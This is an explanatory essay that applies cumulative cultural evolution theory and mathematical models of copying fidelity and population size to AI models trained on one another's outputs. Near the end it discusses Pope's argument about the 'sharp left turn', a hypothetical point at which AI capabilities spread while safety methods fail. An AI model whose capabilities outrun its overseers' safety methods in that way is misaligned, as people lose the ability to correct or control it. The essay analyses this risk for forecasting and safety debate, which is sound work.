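# Cultural ratchets among AI systems that learn from each other's outputs

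## Cumulative culture and how AI models learn from one another

A large language model is a program that learns to write by adjusting numbers, called weights, until it predicts a body of text well. People wrote almost all of the text used to train early models, but other models now write some of it. Suppose a developer trains model B on text from model A, and then trains model C on text from B. C may be better than A if each model keeps what the last one got right and adds something of its own, or worse if each round of copying loses a little. It may also be about as capable as A but have different opinions or a stronger tendency to please. Or it might improve at arithmetic while forgetting rare facts.

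When model B trains on text produced by model A, and model C trains on text produced by B, the three models form a lineage, and each such step is a generation. People also learn from one another's words and products, and since the 1980s researchers on cultural evolution have described that process with mathematics borrowed from population genetics. Their theory helps separate three easily confused questions about AI. The first is whether knowledge accumulates along a lineage at all. The second is whether accumulation has a threshold, which is a value of some quantity, such as copying accuracy, at which the long-run outcome changes in kind. The third is whether the gain arrives suddenly, which is a separate question because a lineage can pass a threshold and then improve very slowly.

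### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain why human culture looks so unlike that of other animals, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS). The term refers to socially learned knowledge that improves over generations because each generation builds on what the last passed on. Chimpanzees learn nut-cracking from one another, but their technique does not seem to grow more elaborate over the generations. With human tools, somebody makes a crude version, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improvement, perhaps leaving it alone for many generations before somebody improves it again. Tomasello compared this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns one way and cannot slip back. In cumulative culture, the ratchet is the mechanism that preserves improvements.

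Researchers have used the term "cumulative culture" loosely. In *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) drew four core criteria from the competing definitions: (1) an individual changes a behaviour or product, (2) others pick up the change by social learning, (3) the change improves performance on some measure, and (4) these steps repeat, producing successive improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this doesn't meet the fourth criterion because no meerkat refines the habit. Fashions in first names don't meet the third. Homing pigeons meet all four. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route and then flew it with a naive partner. Over five "generations", the experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird of the pair with a new one. These chains ended with shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs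 found in the same number of flights.

If B outscores A after training on A's text, that single improvement does not yet meet the criteria for accumulation. If C outscores both because its developer gave it a larger network or more computing power, the gain did not come from social learning, just as a better-adapted body does not count as culture. For this reason, the fact that newer models usually outperform older ones is not by itself evidence of a ratchet among AI systems. Mesoudi and Thornton define performance by whatever the learners' own evaluations favour, and they accept that a trait learners favour can spread even if it harms reproduction. Similarly, a lineage of models can improve on its developer's tests while getting worse at something nobody tests.

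Mesoudi and Thornton list five ways in which human culture goes beyond the core criteria. Traits can depend on earlier traits, as successive partial solutions to the four-colour problem in mathematics did. One line of technology can branch into several. Separate lines can also recombine, and the share of patents that combine two or more earlier patents has grown since 1870. An invention can change its function, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on the iron hinges used for cathedral doors. Finally, cultural change can create new goals, as the car did by creating a market for better rubber tyres.

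Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes instead between refining the use of a natural phenomenon (Type I) and recruiting a new one (Type II), and argues that only Type II lets improvement continue indefinitely. A chimpanzee that bites a branch to a point can get better at biting, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits the point however skilled the chimpanzee becomes. A sharp stone flake overcomes that limit by exploiting another phenomenon, the cutting power of a hard edge. Refinement can then continue up to a new limit, which fire-hardening raises in turn. Bicycles developed similarly, as makers first put pedals on the front wheel, then enlarged the wheel until riders could hardly balance, and then introduced the chain drive. The pigeons meet all four core criteria, but their routes can improve only until they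 fly straight home.

Models that train on their own output can improve through amplification, in which a model becomes reliable at what it could already do given many attempts, or through compounding, in which gains make further gains possible and carry the model beyond what it could do at the start. This distinction is similar to Derex's but does not match it exactly. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and surpassed every human player. Its gains compounded, but by Derex's standard they count as refinement because the rules of Go fix the space of possible play. Refinement within a closed search space can therefore take a model well beyond human level.

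Researchers disagree about how much cumulative culture depends on accurate copying. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, now doubt that imitation alone can drive a ratchet. Chimpanzees copy others mainly when they have no solution of their own, so a better method does not spread once everyone has one that works. On this account, overcoming that obstacle took deliberate teaching. The obstacle does not apply to models in training, because training changes the weights whether or not the model already had a workable answer. Other researchers doubt that people copy faithfully in the first place. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes the anthropologist Dan Sperber's view that listeners rebuild a story at each telling. On this view, Cinderella survives because the pumpkin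 coach is easy to remember and to reinvent. This fits language models rather well. A student model usually adjusts its weights until it writes sentences similar to its teacher's, rather than storing the originals, and it tends to reproduce whatever its architecture and earlier training make easy. Whether there is a minimum fidelity below which nothing accumulates is a question for mathematical models.

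### Two channels of inheritance

In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed dual inheritance theory, the best-known theory of how culture relates to biology. It holds that people inherit both genes and culture, and that each changes the conditions under which the other evolves. *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2010) likens the pair to a symbiosis within one body. Culture usually changes faster, because people get genes only from their two parents but can also learn from peers, elders and strangers, and they choose among what they see. Cultural change can then cause genetic change. After people took up farming, selection favoured extra copies of a gene for digesting starch and, as denser populations met new epidemics, variants that protect against malaria. Genes also make culture possible by supplying the large brain and speech organs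 that most of it depends on. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich's view that culture has often led genetic evolution remains contested.

The traits people acquire through the cultural channel depend on whom they copy. The simplest rule is random copying, in which a learner is equally likely to copy any member of the population. This produces drift, in which traits become more or less common by chance and rare ones vanish when nobody happens to copy them.

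A conformist learner adopts the majority's behaviour with a probability greater than the majority's share of the group. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* (Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, 2019) gives this usual definition and a formula for it. If a share *p* of the group shows a trait, the chance that a learner adopts it is *p*^s / (*p*^s + (1 − *p*)^s), where *s* measures the strength of the bias and *s* = 1 means no bias. With a modest bias of *s* = 1.5, a 70% majority grows to about 78% after one round of copying and 87% after two. Conformity therefore keeps a group's traditions stable and makes rare traits rarer.

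In payoff-biased copying, learners tend to copy successful individuals. In the model in *Cultural linkage*, a learner's chance of copying someone is proportional to that person's payoff, so if three candidates have payoffs of 1, 1 and 2, the third is copied half the time. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* explains that copying the successful works much like natural selection, and random copying much like genetic drift.

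A critical learner copies first, tries the result, and works the problem out independently if the copy disappoints. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposed this strategy in response to a puzzle from the anthropologist Alan Rogers. His 1988 model had shown that copying spreads because it takes less effort than learning alone, until the population is no better off than one in which everybody learns alone. In the 2007 model, critical learning always beats pure copying and typically beats pure individual learning. Other strategies can displace it when copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort than learning alone, or when the environment changes very fast.

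Boyd and Richerson described another force, guided variation, that does not depend on whom learners choose to copy. Each learner alters a trait in the same direction before passing it on. Unlike selection, which requires variety, guided variation shifts even a uniform population. It is a plausible cause of change when every AI model in a lineage tends to rewrite what it reads in the same way.

### From culture to model training

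*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) supplied the framework that most of this work shares. It divides cultural evolution into variation, transmission and selection, and describes machines as active in all three. Image generators recombine concepts, chatbots pass on what people have written, and recommendation algorithms pick what people see. People also select when they rate a chatbot's answers, choose one product over another or curate training data. The paper is mostly about human culture, but it also lists machines' learning from machine-made content among the forces of selection.

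For a lineage of models, the two channels are weights and text. A developer can start B from A's weights and continue training, or start B from other weights and give it only what A wrote. The channels influence each other, since a model's weights determine the text it produces and that text shapes the next model's weights. They do not correspond exactly to genes and culture, because what a model learns from text goes into its weights, which a successor can inherit, whereas what a person learns never enters the genes. For this reason, Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, compares inherited weights to an individual's memory and treats only pretrained weights that every generation starts from afresh as the slow, gene-like layer. In Le's experiments with small models, inherited weights preserved more facts than copied text did, including outdated ones.

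A third route involves no training. A model reads notes, shared files or instructions while it is running, and these affect what it does next without changing its weights. Their influence ends when the text is gone. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses such lasting artifacts as the cultural channel for a population of AI agents, and the agents' survival and reproduction as the biological one. In *GlossoGen* (2026), only strong models could develop their own language, but weaker ones could adopt it. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) combines this route with training. Its agents save peer-approved solutions to a shared memory and then train on them.

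Models learn from one another in a few common ways, of which distillation is the most direct. A developer sends a teacher model many questions, collects the answers and trains a student model, often a smaller and cheaper one, to reproduce them. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training data that a model wrote, such as textbook-style explanations, worked problems or rewritten web pages. In self-training, the teacher and the student are the same model. It attempts many problems, a rule selects the better attempts, and training on those produces the next version. An early method, STaR, trained a model only on its own reasoning that had reached the right answer.

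In the remaining form, models learn from one another without anyone deciding that they should. People post text that models wrote, and developers later collect it along with everything else on the web. In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues thought it inevitable that future models would train on such mixtures of human and model text. People also add model output to the mixture when they write down a chatbot's answer as their own.

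Few developers train on everything a model writes, and the ways they choose what to include resemble the copying rules. Le classifies filters for synthetic data by the kind of social learner they resemble. The first row of the table extends Le's scheme to text that nobody selects.

| Copying rule | A human learner | A developer who selects model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Random | copies anyone | keeps the outputs as they come, or a random share |
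| Conformist | joins the majority more often than its size warrants | keeps the outputs that a model rates as most likely, or that most resemble existing text |
| Payoff-biased | copies whoever does best | keeps the outputs with the highest score on a task |
| Critical | tries the copy and starts afresh if it fails | tests the outputs against the world and replaces failures |

The last two rows overlap, since a program that checks answers also produces a score. For Le, the important difference is where the filter gets its information. Unlike a preference for familiar-looking text, a test against the world adds information that the lineage did not have.

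### Where the analogy breaks

Model weights are stored in a file, so a developer can copy them without error and keep old versions indefinitely. If model C turns out worse than model B, the developer can discard C and go back to B. No human society could recover a lost craft this way. Anyone who holds the earlier weights therefore already has a crude ratchet, although a stored model becomes outdated as the world changes. Anyone who has only a model's text, such as an outside company training on a competitor's answers, is still exposed to copying loss.

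Developers also choose training data on purpose. Human learners choose what they copy, which is why Richerson and colleagues give such weight to biased copying, but a model has no say in its initial training data. The developers' selection is closer to breeding than to apprenticeship, and they can reverse or redirect it within one generation.

Successive commercial models come months apart, compared with decades for human generations, and in Le's experiments a lineage of ten small models took about three minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Theories that measure time in generations apply to AI models unchanged, but a process that took people ten thousand years could finish before anyone had studied it.

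Population size is the hardest part of the human theory to apply to AI. In the human theory, a large population helps because more people make different attempts and learners have more people to copy. One AI model can serve millions of users, but all its running copies share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so it is unclear whether they should count as many individuals or as one. Morgan and colleagues show that the method of counting can change which behaviour appears more common. In their example, two members of a group of five perform behaviour A 25 times each, and the other three perform behaviour B ten times each. Most individuals perform B, but A occurs more often, by 50 instances to 30, so a population of conformists will drift towards A or B depending on how they count. A training corpus is a collection of instances, so a model that writes a great deal has more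 weight in it than a crowd of people who each write a little, unless the developer removes repetition or adjusts for source.

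## Mathematical models of when copied knowledge accumulates

Each generation loses some knowledge in copying and adds some of its own, so a lineage accumulates knowledge only when it adds more than it loses. A short calculation illustrates this with made-up numbers that do not describe any real population or AI model.

### A stock of knowledge

In a simple model, knowledge is a stock of separate items, such as facts or techniques. A share *s* of the items survives each round of copying, and each generation adds *m* new ones. If one generation holds *K* items, the next holds *sK* + *m*. The stock stops growing when the losses, (1 − *s*)*K*, equal the additions, at *K* = *m* / (1 − *s*). The results below assume five new items per generation and a stock that starts at zero.

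| Share that survives copying | Final stock | Generations to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 69 |

Raising fidelity from 90% to 99% cuts the share lost from 10% to 1%, which makes the final stock ten times as large. The relation is steep but has no threshold, because the stock levels off at every value of *s* below 1, and slightly better copying gives a slightly higher plateau.

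So far the additions have not depended on what the lineage already knows, but knowledge often helps to produce more knowledge, as when one proof technique suggests another. If each existing item leads to *b* new items per generation on average, the next generation holds (*s* + *b*)*K* + *m* items. If *s* + *b* is below 1, the stock still levels off, now at *m* / (1 − *s* − *b*). If it is above 1, the stock grows without limit, so this version does have a threshold. With *b* = 0.04, a fidelity of 0.95 gives a plateau of 500 items, while a fidelity of 0.97 gives growth that settles at about 1% per generation.

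Growth of 1% per generation is so slow that at first it is hard to tell apart from growth that eventually levels off. Starting from nothing, the lineage below the threshold has 48 items after ten generations and the lineage above it has 52. After 50 generations they have 197 and 322, and after 100 they have 317 and 852. Someone who measured both lineages for only ten generations could easily miss that the one below the threshold has a ceiling.

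### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People who argue about whether progress will be discontinuous may mean a threshold, a sudden jump, or a break from the past trend. These can occur separately.

A threshold becomes apparent when comparing lineages that differ in some parameter. In the example above, lineages with fidelities of 0.95 and 0.97 have very different long-run outcomes, although neither changes abruptly.

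A jump in time, a large change within one lineage over a short period, can happen without any parameter changing. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process* (Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2025) models a population whose members invent traits at a constant rate, learn everything that a randomly chosen teacher knows, and lose it all at death. In the simulations, the population's knowledge grows steadily for a long time and then collapses almost to zero at an unpredictable moment. The mathematics resembles that of an infection, which can persist in a population for a long time and then die out by chance. Averaging over many such populations would hide these collapses. Stored weights protect a lineage of AI models against such a collapse only if somebody notices the loss.

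A break from the past trend is a departure from what the earlier curve would have predicted. Suppose that a lineage's stock of knowledge grows by 1% per generation until an improvement in training raises the rate to 3%. Fifty generations later, the stock is 4.4 times as large, compared with 1.6 times under the old trend. This is a break from the trend even though the stock never jumped and the lineage was already above the threshold. Conversely, growth at a constant percentage produces ever larger absolute gains, which may feel sudden at the time even though the trend has not changed.

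### Population size and the loss of skills

The stock model has no selection, because every item has the same chance of surviving. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the best-known model with selection in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), to explain why the people of Tasmania had much simpler technology than their neighbours in Australia. Rising seas cut Tasmania off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items, while Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made bone tools too. At one site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago.

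In Henrich's model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Because copying is inaccurate, the typical learner ends up less skilled than that person by an amount *α*, and learners differ from one another by an amount that depends on a second number, *β*. Henrich assumes that their skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. A few learners in that tail may surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them.

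For a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* learners is on average *β*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the typical learner, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since the typical learner is *α* below the previous best, the change in skill per generation is

change = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Henrich reaches this result through the Price equation, a general formula for change under selection. Skill improves if the expression is positive, which requires more than a critical number of learners:

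*N** = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

For a hard skill with *α* = 8 and *β* = 1, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the person copied, and the critical number is about 1,674. If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, a gain of 0.87 per generation becomes a loss of 0.52. For an easier skill with *α* = 6, the critical number is only 227, so the same drop only slows improvement. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which bone tools vanished while stone tools became somewhat finer. Henrich estimated that a population of 4,000 had about 800 learners for a typical skill, after excluding children, older people and the sex that did not practise it.

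Henrich's model therefore has a threshold, but just below it skill declines only slowly. Learners in the model never copy exactly. A larger average loss of skill in copying makes accumulation harder, but a wider spread of results makes it easier, because selection depends on variation.

### What counts as population size for AI

The formula helps determine whether a million running copies of one AI model count as many individuals or one, because *N* is only the number of tries from which the next generation can pick the best. The textbook chapter *Demography*, which rebuilds the mathematical model as a simulation, describes *N* as the number of values drawn from the distribution of skill. If one language model makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem and a verifier keeps the best for training, *N* is 1,000, but it falls to one if 1,000 copies of that model all give the same answer.

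Real attempts by one model fall somewhere in between, because their errors overlap. In Henrich's terms, learners who all make the same mistakes have a large *α* and a small *β*. Halving *β* in the example of the hard skill raises the critical number from 1,674 to about five million. Adding more attempts helps little, because the gain per generation grows with the logarithm of *N*, so ten times as many attempts add only 2.3*β* to it. More varied attempts, whether from different models, different prompts or more randomness in sampling, may therefore help more than a larger number of them, as long as the variety doesn't lower their average quality too much.

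Henrich's formula also assumes that learners can find the best attempt. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, examined this assumption in a related model by Powell and colleagues, who had used population growth to explain the appearance of modern human behaviour in the Late Pleistocene. When Vaesen made learners copy at random or conform to what is typical, the effect of population size vanished. So a developer who samples more outputs but keeps the most typical ones should not expect the benefit that Henrich's formula describes. The simulation *Effective population size and cultural evolution* shows that, even among humans, natural and cultural selection often make the effective population size of a trait differ from both the number of people and the number of teachers.

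### The dispute over the human evidence

Vaesen also tested whether Henrich's result depends on the Gumbel distribution. The result largely held with an ordinary bell curve, but it took a larger fall in population to produce the same loss. Vaesen thought it reasonable to assume that everyone copies the best person when explaining a loss, since worse choices would only make the loss more likely, but the assumption is generous when explaining a gain. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population size plays a much smaller role under Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which concerns how the parts of a thing interact.

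Archaeologists and anthropologists have tested the theory against the toolkits of known societies, with mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Among hunter-gatherers, however, several surveys found that the risk of food shortage predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a count by Collard and co-authors in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population hypothesis. Laboratory evidence is also mixed. In a paper-plane experiment, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the most improvement in the smaller populations.

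Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) answered an earlier round of this criticism in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argued that the negative studies had counted the members of each group, when the theory concerns the number of people who share information. Many of those groups were in close contact with their neighbours, so a group's size is a poor measure of that number. They also cited experiments in which larger or better-connected groups accumulated more skill, and evidence that children and adults prefer to learn from successful people. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on past societies, because few records show who learned from whom. This is less of a problem for AI systems, since a developer can log every attempt and every selection.

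### How accurate copying has to be

Henrich varied the number of learners, while other researchers have asked how accurately learners must copy for knowledge to accumulate. In the standard reference, a 2012 simulation by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, small increases in fidelity were enough to make culture cumulative and mattered more than the rate of invention. The likely reason, given by Montrey and Shultz (2020) in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, is that the more knowledge a group has, the more it must rediscover whenever transmission fails. They add that mathematical models often have a threshold of fidelity below which culture does not accumulate.

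Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) found one such threshold in a simulation of human evolution, described in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They simulated 50 groups over 200,000 generations. Individuals can learn alone or from others, and both their brain size and their tendency to learn from others evolve. Larger brains hold more knowledge but raise the risk of death, and knowledge lowers that risk. Fidelity, *τ*, is the average share of another person's knowledge that a learner acquires by copying them, with random variation between learners. Muthukrishna and colleagues count a culture as cumulative when an individual working alone would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching its average level of knowledge.

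When everyone starts out as a social learner, cumulative culture evolves under a wide range of conditions once *τ* exceeds about 0.85. When everyone starts out learning alone, which the team considers more realistic, *τ* must be almost 1, because a rare individual who copies others gains little when there is little knowledge worth copying. The model also handicaps social learners, which may exaggerate the result.

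In the simulation, 0.85 is the point at which natural selection favours brains that rely on copying. It is not a suitable target for language models, which do not have to evolve a willingness to copy because developers choose their training data. The dependence on the starting point is more likely to apply to them. A lineage that begins with a rich stock of human text already has something worth copying, unlike the simulation's solitary learners.

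A more recent model leads to a different conclusion. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models a chain of learners who estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. Each learner sees one new observation, updates its belief by the rules of probability, and passes the belief on through a channel that can carry only a limited number of bits of information. The paper compares the accuracy of the estimates after 20 generations for channels of different capacity.

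The relation is smooth but steep. Below about 7 bits, later generations do worse than the first. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy typically falls for a few generations, recovers and then levels off. Above 10 bits, learning is almost as good as with perfect communication. In the steep part of the curve, a difference of a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge keeps accumulating or stops.

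Chains that pass on two or three bits end up worse than chains that pass on none. A poor channel can also be worse than no channel. With a capacity of zero, the receiver always gets the same default belief, which amounts to confidence that the three outcomes are equally likely. The true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the learner first has to overcome a firm, mistaken belief that the first generation didn't have. A student model that picks up a teacher's confidence without the evidence behind it could have a similar problem, although real training is far more complicated than this chain.

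Prystawski and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such chain can learn. The chain's success depends on both how much information passes between generations and how much each generation learns from new observations. Perfect copying is not enough if nobody observes anything new. This is a formal reason to expect fresh data to matter for AI lineages even when distillation is very accurate.

### Why the models disagree

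The results differ mainly because the models include different kinds of feedback and measure different outcomes.

| Model | What varies | Do gains make further gains easier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock model without feedback | Share of items that survive | No | Steep, no threshold |
| Stock model with feedback | Share of items that survive | Yes | Threshold where *s* + *b* = 1 |
| Henrich | Number of learners | No | Threshold where skill loss turns into gain |
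| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Average share of knowledge copied | Yes, through larger brains and groups | Threshold near 0.85 or near 1, depending on the start |
| Prystawski and colleagues | Bits passed on | No, the target is fixed | Smooth, steep curve |

In the stock model, feedback alone creates the threshold. The model by Muthukrishna and colleagues has a lot of feedback, because knowledge supports larger groups and larger brains, which in turn hold more knowledge. In the model by Prystawski and colleagues, learners estimate three fixed numbers, so better estimates only bring them closer to the truth and don't give them new things to learn. Henrich's model has a threshold without feedback, at the point where skill switches from falling to rising, and this switch can occur even if the rate of change varies smoothly. Prystawski and colleagues also use "threshold" in this sense, for the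 point where learning from others starts to beat learning alone.

After only 20 generations, a threshold in the long-run outcome still looks like a smooth curve, just as the two lineages at the start of this section were almost level after ten. An experiment on a short chain of AI models could therefore find a smooth relation between fidelity and performance even if a longer chain would show a threshold.

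In all of these models, fidelity can rise without a trade-off. Nakata and Takezawa (2023) introduced one in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. Their simulated learners look for routes through a network in which more distant goals bring larger rewards, and each generation divides a fixed number of rounds between following its teacher's route and exploring alone. More teaching led to more accumulation when learners had too little time to master the task by themselves, but more exploration was better when the task was easier for the time available. Teachers who always demonstrated what they believed to be the best route produced less accumulation than teachers who sometimes varied it.

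In the stock model, this kind of trade-off can cancel out the benefit of better copying. If raising *s* from 0.90 to 0.95 also halves the number of new items from 5 to 2.5, the stock still levels off at 50. A developer faces a similar choice when dividing computing power between training a student model to imitate a teacher and letting it explore on its own.

### Where jumps come from

In most of these models, change is gradual, at least on average. The archaeological record seems less regular, with long periods of little change between bursts of new tools. Researchers have often attributed the bursts to changes in climate or in the brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) showed that cultural evolution alone can also produce them.

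In the model, simulated populations occasionally make a "lucky leap", a major invention that nobody could have derived from existing tools. Each leap makes several related tools useful, and people invent these fairly quickly. If the population forgets the leap, it loses the related tools too. The toolkit therefore grows and shrinks in small steps, but as long as the parameters stay fixed, it fluctuates around a steady size. In one run with 20 individuals, that size was about 480 tools.

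Larger jumps occur when an invention changes the model's parameters. A new way of producing food may allow the population to grow. The steady number of tools rises with the square of the population, so a population 1.4 times as large can eventually keep about twice as many tools. An invention such as writing may instead reduce how quickly people forget. The toolkit then expands rapidly towards its new steady size. If the population loses the invention that preserved its knowledge, the toolkit shrinks again.

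Whether the result looks sudden depends partly on luck. Kolodny and colleagues ran the same simulation twice with identical parameters. In one run, the inventions that raised the population came far apart, so the toolkit grew in steps and levelled off between them. In the other, they came close together, and the toolkit grew fairly smoothly. A burst in a historical record is therefore not enough to show that some underlying ability changed, and inventions that raised the population may have occurred even where the record is smooth.

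In the stock model, these inventions raise *s*, *b* or *m* from within. Better training methods or verifiers could do the same for a lineage of AI models, especially if the models help to develop them. Such a change might move the lineage across the threshold, but the stock could still grow by only 1% per generation afterwards. A jump would be visible only if the new plateau were much higher than the old one and the lineage approached it quickly.

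Real data on small steps and leaps come from programming contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*. Each contest lasted about a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly. Once the organisers had scored an entry, its code and score were normally public, and anyone could copy and change the code. On average, the best solution at the end of a contest scored 40 times better than the first.

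Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader by the researchers' measure. They call a small change to the leading entry a "tweak" and a very different solution a "leap". Tweaks outnumbered leaps by between two and three to one among all entries, and by 16 to 1 among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But successful leaps improved the score about 11 times as much on average as successful tweaks. Combining these two ratios suggests that tweaks contributed around 60% of the total improvement and leaps around 40%, though individual gains varied enormously.

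Copying the leader reduced diversity as the contests went on, because almost everyone worked on versions of the same solution. But it also led entries to combine more people's ideas. A typical entry copied directly from about three earlier ones, but its lines of code came from 49 original sources. Miu and colleagues warn that a group may settle for less than the best available solution because it has already put so much work into the one it has.

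These contests resemble self-training with a verifier more closely than most human examples do. Participants could copy code without error, an automatic score identified the best entry, and nothing useful disappeared from the record. They show that steady small gains and occasional jumps can occur together when copying is perfect. They cannot show what happens when copying loses information or, because each contest's task was fixed, when solving one problem opens up another.

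Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated societies whose problems change along with their technologies. Each society earns resources by matching its technology to its problems, and it can earn more from more complex problems. It spends those resources on changing both. The vast majority of societies eventually ran out of resources. Growth continued without limit only when technologies and problems evolved together, with enough selection to keep the technology effective and enough random change to keep disturbing the match. In the stock model, by contrast, *b* stays constant, which assumes that new and worthwhile problems will always be within reach. If a lineage trained on a fixed set of problems, *b* would fall as it solved them, and growth that began above the threshold would eventually level off.

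## What the human case implies about sudden gains in AI

Because mathematical models allow both smooth and abrupt accumulation, people who forecast AI progress have looked to history for evidence of which to expect. Most of them cite the rise of humans. Their argument has four steps:

1. Human brains changed gradually after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated a few million years ago.
2. Human power rose abruptly by comparison. Humans have altered more than a third of the Earth's land surface and reached the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts.
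3. Accumulated culture explains the gap, because each generation of humans started from what earlier ones had worked out.
4. AI systems may cross a similar line, after which their power would also rise abruptly.

The third step draws mostly on Henrich, whose model of skill loss in Tasmania also treats technology as a product of groups. Henrich argues that a combination of cognitive, social and ecological factors came together well over a million years ago, and advises against looking for a single "magic bullet" such as language or tools. In this account, know-how then favoured bigger brains and better learners, who accumulated more know-how. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) add that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had several independent inventors. They conclude that inventions depend more on ideas already in circulation than on lone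 geniuses.

If the same idea applies to AI, models must first become moderately good at working things out alone before learning from one another becomes worthwhile and their capability climbs quickly. But AI developers largely escape a constraint that shaped the human case. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, the burden of a brain rises faster than its size, which favors spreading knowledge over many small brains that copy one another. Doubling the size of an AI model only roughly doubles the cost of training it on the same data, and the model does not die of old age. A developer can therefore put more of the learning into one model.

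### How gradual and how abrupt

Human brains grew gradually, over more than two million years, but the total growth was large, and they are now about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

How abrupt the second step looks depends on the starting date. A commenter on an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives a rough chronology: stone tools 2.5 million years ago, fire 1.5 million, *Homo sapiens* 300,000, the spread out of Africa 55,000, farming 12,000 and writing 6,000. By these dates, our species spent 96% of its history without farming. The commenter concludes that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over its relatives and that farming is a better candidate for the turning point.

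Economic growth also accelerated more than once. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts growth at about 0.02% a year 10,000 years ago, 0.2% before the Industrial Revolution and 2% now. At those rates, an economy doubles in about 3,500, 350 and 35 years. These accelerations broke from the earlier trend but were not jumps, and Patel notes that someone looking closely at 1770 would not find one decisive invention.

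The human record also doesn't show how long an AI transition would take in calendar time. About 480 human generations have passed in the 12,000 years since the first farms. At one release every four months, commercial models would take 160 years to go through as many generations.

### Pope's reply

In *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Quintin Pope accepts that the human rise was abrupt but attributes it to something that AI development lacks. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

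Pope compares learning within a lifetime to genetic evolution. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but almost all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and natural selection then makes one small adjustment to the genes. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Human power could therefore surge without any sudden improvement in brains, because culture preserved knowledge that had previously been lost with each death.

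Pope argues that developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they pass on data, methods and model outputs to the next. Each new model may start from fresh weights, but it uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering everything learned in training them would add little.

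To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one about a billion times the resources of the outer one and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have experimented with nested training. In one method, the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer one, and later work matched the method's performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

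Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast in two ways. AI systems might do more and more of the research that improves AI, or they might seek their own new training data, for example by running biology experiments. Pope expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would release such a large reserve at once, and researchers could study both in existing systems first.

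The figure of 100,000 is an illustration, not a measurement. It counts updates, and most of what a brain learns, such as how to balance on a particular branch, would be useless to anyone else. But Pope's argument holds as long as the ratio is very large, and a much smaller ratio than 100,000 would still leave culture far ahead of genes.

### Whether anyone understands the human case

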